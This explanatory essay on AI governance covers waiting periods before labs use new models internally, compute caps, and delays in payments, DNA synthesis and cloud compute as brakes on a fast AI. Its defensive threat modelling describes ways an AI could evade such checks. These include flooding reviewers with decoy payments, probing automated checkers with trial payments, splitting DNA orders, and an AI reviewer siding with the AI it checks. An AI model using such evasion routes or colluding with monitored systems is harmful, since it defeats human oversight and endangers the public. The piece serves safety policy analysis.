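The AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer wait in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026). Under that proposal, companies could use an AI for AI research only if it had been trained at least nine months earlier. In the simple model with a 120-day doubling time, this wait would delay superintelligence by about 17 months.

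Another option is to limit how much computing power a company spends on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. Such a cap works like a rate limit on the whole company. It reduces the number of experiments, whichever model plans them, so a company can't get around it by switching back to an older model.

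Lifland and Dean compare the two approaches in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026). They slightly prefer the cap because it slows research immediately, but they think waiting periods have long-term advantages and would ideally combine the two. They consider the choice close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

### Time for testing

Gould and Bostock measure only the total delay, whereas Amodei also wants time for people to examine each model. The testing time can be much longer than the delay it causes, because earlier models keep working while testers examine the new one. For example, if six generations each wait 60 days, testers get 360 days in total, but superintelligence might arrive only 126 days later.

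The waiting period imposes little burden, so a company can accept it more easily. Whether that is a strength depends on what the wait is for. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so he sees the light burden as a reason to want something stronger. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

Fourteen days is short for a serious examination. METR worked inside Anthropic for 78 days, though it was studying the company's rate of progress, not testing one new model. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a more detailed proposal, with a wait that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The wait might have to grow because more capable models may have problems that appear only during long tasks, when the model has a memory of earlier work,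 or when many copies interact.

Testers also need someone who can act on what they find. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a company from using a dangerous model internally. Lifland supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing such risks is still poor. Under the 14-day experiment, Anthropic itself decides whether to use the model internally.

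The exemption for safety work also means the new model may already be in use inside the company while testing continues. Under annawang's stricter proposal, developers could use the model during the wait only to test its safety, except in an emergency approved by an outside auditor. Anthropic's version gives safety researchers their best tool sooner, but an undiscovered fault in the model could affect their work.

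### When the clock starts

If the waiting period begins when training ends, the rule has to define when that is. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may keep training one after they have started using it. Under annawang's proposal, the wait starts when the developer gives an auditor a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the exact checkpoint. Changing the model changes the hash, so a developer can't start the wait with one version and secretly substitute another. PyPI closed a similar gap when it stopped publishers from adding files to old releases.

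A developer could also try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant. Suppose the rule covers any model at least 20% better than the one before. Four successive improvements of 10% would each fall below that threshold, but together they would make the model 46% better. The proposal prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. The second 10% improvement would then bring the total to 21% and trigger a wait.

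Training can continue during the wait. If it had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep improving their training methods, which could produce a larger jump when training resumed.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wants the waiting period to start only when the public can use the model. According to AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, Patel accepts that people might misuse a powerful model, but argues that using it to build its successor is riskier. On his view, a company that isn't confident enough to release a model to the public should not use it to build the next one.

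His condition that the clock start at public release could lengthen the wait considerably. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. If training had ended in February and a 60-day wait had started then, Anthropic could have used Mythos for capabilities research from April. If the wait had started at a public release in June, Anthropic could not have done so until August.

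Patel also expects companies to keep more of their best models to themselves. Public releases may become unpopular as AI replaces more workers, and a company may expect to earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling access to its current models. He cites a leaked investment letter that says Anthropic's own staff and systems account for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. If that is right, the company needs customers less than it used to, and a rule tied to public release would give it a new reason to serve them.

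AdamYedidia finds most of this persuasive but doubts that an uneventful public release is strong evidence that a model is safe to use in building its successor. That doubt seems right. Millions of users can find faults that a small testing team would miss, but few of them ask a model to design and train another AI. A public release also gives attackers the model before the wait has produced any results.

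### Checking the wait and the safety exemption

People outside Anthropic have little way of knowing whether it keeps to the 14-day wait. techtrenches.dev objects that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check, record which jobs used the new model or publish the records. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work, though the essay suggests an evaluator could judge this.

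Safety research is hard to separate from work that helps build the next model. Suppose a safety team uses a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions. The answer may make future models safer, but a model that follows instructions better is also more useful for research. If the team shares its results with the rest of the company, the new model has contributed to its successor during the waiting period without anyone breaking the rule.

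Records of computer use would make compliance easier to check. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the computing power, model and data used for each job, and that an independent auditor verify a summary. In supplements to the proposal, they explain how the same logs could show whether a company had used a model too early. They admit that the basic scheme is not robust enough against a company determined to cheat, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. That error would matter more for a ban on using one model than for a cap on total computing power, because a few short jobs could be enough to get valuable advice from the banned model.

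Independent evaluators inside the company, which Anthropic already has, could examine such jobs. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators need to see the research to tell whether a job labelled as safety work really is safety work.

Amodei anticipates part of this criticism in his essay. He writes that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, calls the 14 days a small first step and says Anthropic may extend them. He also argues only a law can make sure other companies comply. Häggström objects to making the longer wait depend on competitors, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

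If every company waited 60 days, the one that finished training first would keep its lead, as with any uniform delay. Anthropic's own rule delays only Anthropic, so a rival that finishes training on the same day can start using its new model immediately. Anthropic loses up to 14 days with each new model, and usually less because it can keep using its earlier models.

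## Slowing the interfaces a fast AI must act through

Anthropic can make its own model wait because it runs the model. A bank can't make a stranger's AI wait, but it can hold a payment the AI has ordered. To have large effects outside a computer, an AI would probably need to move money, obtain materials or get more machines to run on. Banks, companies that make DNA to order and companies that rent out computing power already make some customers wait or pass a check.

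### Holding a suspicious payment

British banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day, and most payments arrive within seconds. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for longer. The government's press release, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, describes the change as an extra 72 hours to investigate. According to the banks' regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, a hold can last until the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order, so an order that arrives on a Thursday can wait until the following Wednesday (*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments*, 2024).

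By the end of the next business day, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment isn't sufficient grounds by itself. The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank, and must release the payment as soon as it is satisfied. In Schwartau's terms, the protection lasts four business days, but only if detection takes no more than one.

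The power covers only sterling payments within the UK that the customer authorized. It doesn't cover card payments that the seller initiates, and larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out. It doesn't apply when the bank suspects the payer. If an AI tricked a pensioner into sending it money, the pensioner's bank could hold the payment. If the payment went through and the AI moved the money between accounts it controlled, the banks would have to rely on money-laundering law instead.

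An AI assistant that pays a customer's bills is a harder case, because if it sends money to the wrong place by its own mistake, it isn't clear that anybody has been dishonest. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA and the Treasury are considering whether the rules need to change for payments that AI systems start on their own.

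### Whether the holds have reduced fraud

Nobody has measured the effect of the holds. The best evidence comes from an evaluation of a different policy, which also began in October 2024. That policy requires payment firms to reimburse most victims of scams in which a criminal persuades someone to send money, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that losses to these scams over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant payment system, were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023.

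Frontier Economics left the law on payment holds out of the evaluation, so we can't credit that law with any of the fall. A simple comparison of losses before and after October 2024 could not separate the effects of the two policies either.

In another count, UK Finance, the banks' trade association, found that losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported. UK Finance explains that it dates a scam by when the firm closed the claim, whereas Frontier Economics used the date of the payment. If someone put money into a fake investment in 2023 and discovered the fraud in 2025, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025. Its count is therefore slow to show an improvement, while Frontier's misses recent scams that victims haven't noticed yet.

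Firms seem to use delays more when they have to pay for the losses. Of the 23 firms that described their actions to Frontier Economics, eight had introduced or changed payment delays. Six of the eight were among the 12 firms that had not previously followed a voluntary reimbursement code. One such firm built a system for holding and releasing payments and reported losses about 50% lower than forecast. However, that comparison relies on the firm's own forecast, and the firm also introduced new detection software and customer warnings.

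The firms gave no comparable figures for how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine, so the harm from the holds is as uncertain as the benefit. There is still good reason to stop a payment before it leaves, because sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the scams that customers reported.

### Bangladesh Bank and the long weekend

In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Most of the money sat in a Manila bank for about four days before they moved it. They did not need to react quickly because they had chosen a time when the people who could stop them would be slow.

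On 15 May 2015, people using false names opened four dollar accounts at RCBC, a Philippine bank, with $500 in each, according to the Inquirer's *Timeline* (2016). Nobody touched the accounts for almost nine months. Dhaka Tribune's *Anatomy of a bank robbery* (2016) says the thieves were waiting for a long weekend.

Bangladesh Bank kept some of its dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Thursday 4 February 2016, the thieves used stolen credentials to send the New York Fed 35 payment orders, worth $951 million according to PCIJ (2020), a Philippine centre for investigative journalism. According to a court document described by The Daily Star, they sent the orders after business hours, at the start of the weekend in Bangladesh, and knew that such transfers are often final once sent.

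| Day | Dhaka | New York | Manila | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 February | After hours | Open | After hours | Thieves send the orders and New York queries some |
| Friday 5 February | Weekend | Open | Open | Thieves withdraw $22.7 million |
| Saturday 6 February | Weekend | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank discovers the fraud |
| Sunday 7 February | Open | Weekend | Weekend | Bangladesh Bank still can't reach New York |
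| Monday 8 February | Open | Open | Holiday | Bangladesh Bank asks RCBC to freeze the money |
| Tuesday 9 February | Open | Open | Open | Nearly $58 million leaves the accounts |

According to Financial Advisor, Bangladesh Bank had few staff at work over the weekend, and a printer error helped hide the fraud until Saturday. Two messages from a bank in New York about doubtful payments had gone unanswered. Officials then called a number from the New York bank's website and sent four emails and a fax, but the bank had closed for its own weekend. On Monday they regained their connection to the international payment-messaging system and found that $101 million was missing.

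Their request to freeze the money reached RCBC late on Monday, during the Chinese New Year holiday. The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared* reports that nearly $58 million left the accounts the next morning. Tuesday was the first day since the theft that all three banks were open.

A 72-hour hold that began on Thursday would have ended on Sunday, when nobody in New York was answering. A hold of four New York business days would have lasted until Wednesday. Britain's power to hold payments counts the same period in business days, which would have suited this case, but it would not have covered international dollar payments made with stolen credentials. Even with a hold until Wednesday, someone in New York would have had to keep the payments on hold until Bangladesh Bank replied.

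The thieves received only about 9% of what they had tried to take. A spelling mistake in one of the orders helped stop most of the rest, according to Fortune's *How a Typo Helped Stop a $1 Billion Bank Heist* (2016). In August 2016, Fortune reported that investigators had recovered only about $18 million. A capable AI would be less likely to misspell a name, and it could easily compare every country's holiday calendar.

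### Orders for synthetic DNA

Customers order DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it. Many suppliers first compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to do both. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but an executive order in May 2025 called for a revision of that policy. The UK's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

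Making the DNA usually takes days or longer, and the supplier can investigate a suspicious order during that time. If production takes seven days and the investigation takes two, an honest customer waits no longer than usual. The supplier can cancel any time before it ships the order, but after delivery it has no practical way to stop the customer from using or copying the DNA.

An order to a supplier that doesn't screen faces no such check, and neither does a laboratory that makes DNA on its own machine. A buyer could split an order between suppliers so that none sees the whole sequence. Planning ahead would help an AI find these gaps. It would still need someone to receive the parcel and do the laboratory work, unless it controlled a laboratory.

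### Rented computing power

Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, typically give new customers little or no access to the most powerful AI chips. Customers have to ask for more, and the company may take minutes to days to decide. Once it agrees, the customer can usually start the machines within minutes without asking again. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs.

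A cloud company can also intervene after the work has started. If an AI needs a week of computing to train a new model, the company has that week to notice and switch off the machines, whereas a bank can stop a payment only before it leaves. But switching off the machines doesn't retrieve anything the AI has already copied elsewhere.

In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends giving each AI agent's work its own identity, so that an operator can cut off one agent without stopping the others. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, suggests sending agents' requests through a gateway that monitors them for sudden bursts of activity. He also recommends login credentials that expire, which would stop an agent at a set time even if nobody has noticed a problem.

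None of this delays an AI that uses a stolen account with plenty of approved capacity, or one that runs on other people's infected machines.

### How many reviewers a hold needs

About 35,000 scam payments a month still go through Faster Payments, according to Frontier Economics, or roughly 48 an hour. If banks detected all of these and held 20 genuine payments for each one, they would hold about 1,000 payments an hour. At six minutes per check, each hour's payments would take 100 hours of work, so 100 reviewers would have to be working at all times. If each reviewer checked payments for 35 hours a week, the banks would need 480 reviewers to cover every hour of the week, including nights and weekends.

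Six minutes is optimistic for a difficult case. Firms told Frontier Economics that persuading a victim to stop can take several calls, some lasting hours.

With 80 reviewers, the banks can check only 800 payments an hour, so the backlog grows by 200. If the reviewers take payments in order of arrival, the time until holds start to expire before anyone has checked the payment is

**w × a / (a − c)**

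where w is the length of the hold, a is the number of payments held per hour and c is the number that the reviewers can check per hour.

| Reviewers | Growth of the backlog per hour | Time covered by a one-hour hold | Time covered by a 72-hour hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 4 days | 300 days |
| 90 | 100 | 10 hours | 30 days |
| 80 | 200 | 5 hours | 15 days |
| 50 | 500 | 2 hours | 6 days |

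After that time, the banks have to either let unchecked payments through or keep holding them, which stops legitimate business. A longer hold helps with a temporary surge because the reviewers can catch up later, but it only postpones the consequences of a permanent shortage of reviewers.

An AI could deliberately create a shortage of reviewers. If it added 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking payments an hour, even 100 reviewers would fall behind. With a 72-hour hold, after six days some payments would start to reach the end of the hold unchecked, and from then on half of all payments would go unchecked. Limiting how many payments one customer can have pending would make this harder, provided the bank could tell which accounts belonged to the same customer.

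If reviewers started with the largest payments, the AI could make many small ones instead. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that prevention is "almost non-existent" for purchase scams and single low-value payments, because checking them all would overwhelm its staff.

### Letting software do the checking

Software can do much of this work. One bank told Frontier Economics that it uses 33 AI-driven models to decide which payments its staff should discuss with customers. If software could safely clear 950 of the 1,000 held payments, five people could check the other 50.

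The bank then has to trust the software's decisions about the 950. Suppose the software detects 99% of harmful payments. If its mistakes were random, about ten out of 1,000 harmful payments would get through. But software often makes the same mistake on every payment of the same kind, so an AI that found one kind of harmful payment the software misses could send 1,000 of them. The AI could search for one with small trial payments, which would cost little if they failed.

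Adding a second automated reviewer helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 1 in 100 harmful payments would both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent, but might both miss almost 1 in 100 if they relied on the same underlying model. A copy of the AI under review would be a poor reviewer for the same reason. It might also side with the AI it was supposed to check, since an automated reviewer may have a stake in the result.

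Another danger is that a reviewer may read messages or documents written by the AI it is checking. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky gives the example of a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's support ticket. He says AI agents should treat such text as information and take their permissions only from the operator's own system.

An operator can measure some of the risk by planting harmful test cases in the queue. If the software catches all of 300 randomly chosen cases, its true miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%. The test doesn't measure how well the software would detect a new trick that an AI had spent the equivalent of weeks preparing.

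According to the Dhaka Tribune, the money stolen in the Bangladesh theft passed automatic checks at the receiving bank, RCBC, whose system then credited it without human involvement.

### Other routes, slower defenders and exemptions

Attackers can move to an interface that doesn't make them wait. Frontier Economics found that losses to scams using international payments, which the reimbursement policy doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses to scams involving payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Most people interviewed for the evaluation thought criminals had at least partly changed routes. Frontier Economics could not say how much of the increase this explained, and the cryptocurrency scams had been growing since early 2023.

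If the whole £39 million increase in international scams came from criminals changing routes, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall in scams over Faster Payments. This comparison is rough because the two figures are based on different ways of dating scams. Criminals also move between firms. One small payment firm said that fraudsters it blocks open accounts elsewhere, and called the process "endless".

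*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that national institutions make AI spread at different speeds in different societies. Checks on payments, DNA and computing power are likely to differ between countries too, and a strict rule in one country does little against an AI that can get the same service from another.

Delays also slow the people trying to limit the damage. A laboratory may need DNA urgently to develop a vaccine, and a security team may need hundreds of machines to analyse an attack. Even in normal times, a hold on a payment can disrupt a company's payroll, its suppliers or a property purchase, payment firms told Frontier Economics.

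Switching off an AI may leave its earlier actions waiting to take effect. If an AI submits 1,000 actions an hour and each waits an hour, 1,000 are pending when somebody switches it off, and the operator has to cancel those too. Tsipursky recommends drills in which an employee withdraws an agent's permission halfway through a set of harmless simulated tasks, then checks independently whether the queued changes and any tasks passed to other agents have stopped.

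It may also be unclear who can give the order. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the customer should decide to shut down an AI that is part of a company's software, and warns that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that depend on it. In July 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to halt them. That would help when the developer still controls the machines, but a bank would also need its own way to cancel the AI's payments.

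Exempting defenders from the wait would let them respond faster, but it would also make their accounts more valuable to steal. Drift's attackers targeted its Security Council for this reason. Larger British companies that opt out of payment holds create a similar risk, since a thief who deceived their staff would not face that hold.

Exempting only cancellations from the delay, as with the power to pause an Ethereum contract, limits the harm a thief can do. But some defenders also need to buy or send things quickly. A bank could give them a separate account with a spending limit, and a cloud company could give them credentials that expire after a few hours. Tsipursky adds that any other agents they use should inherit the same limits. These restrictions may force defenders to renew their access in the middle of an emergency.

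### Would a slow world hold back a fast mind?

Many things take time even without new delays, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that this limits how quickly AI can change the world. As *Grounded Scaling* (2026) summarizes their position, AI will spread much like earlier general-purpose technologies, at the pace that institutions and regulations adapt.

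Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as a mind that can do everything a human mind can, only much faster. Physical events would seem very slow to it, so he expects it to prefer digital work, where it would wait less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes Leopold Aschenbrenner's later argument that highly capable AI could adapt itself to organizations, remove the obstacles to its own use and learn on the job. The paper also notes that public resistance or a political backlash could slow this process.

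Part of the disagreement is about how many times an AI has to act, see what happens and try again. If a project needs R such rounds one after another, its total time is

**R × (s + h / k)**

where s is the time the outside world takes in each round, h is the time a person would spend thinking and k is how many times faster than a person the AI thinks. Suppose a laboratory project needs 40 rounds, each with ten days of experiments and five days of human thought. A person would take 600 days. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would take just over 400, so speed alone saves only a third of the time. But if the AI used its extra thinking to design better experiments and needed only ten rounds, it would finish in about 100 days.

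To support Bostrom's side, researchers would have to show that more thinking greatly reduces the number of rounds. They could test this by giving an AI and a group of experts the same laboratory problem and counting how many experiments each needs. Gran Turismo Sophy practised on its track beforehand, but a fast mind can't do that in an unfamiliar laboratory or government office, and may have to learn about it at the same pace as everyone else.

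Narayanan and Kapoor's side would have to show that slow institutions also restrain an AI that doesn't ask for permission. A hospital may take years to approve an AI system, but a thief can attack its computers without approval. Their side would need evidence that the most harmful plans contain slow steps that an AI can't avoid, prepare for or carry out in parallel. The Bangladesh theft gives this view some support, since most of the payments never reached the thieves, though that outcome depended partly on one spelling mistake.

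The evidence from how quickly AI has spread so far is inconclusive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet economy-wide effects had not appeared. Organizations may be slow to use AI well, or the benefits may come only after they have reorganized their work.

*Grounded Scaling* accepts that institutions limit adoption but predicts that AI agents will improve much faster once the software around them can reliably verify their work. It says that Narayanan and Kapoor's view is right if the agents' success rate rises smoothly instead. This test would be useful for judging how fast businesses can put AI to work, but less useful for judging attackers, who may need to succeed only once.

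The number of rounds also determines how much a mandated delay achieves. A one-day wait in each round adds 40 days to a project with 40 rounds, but only one day to a theft planned for nine months and carried out with a single set of payment orders.
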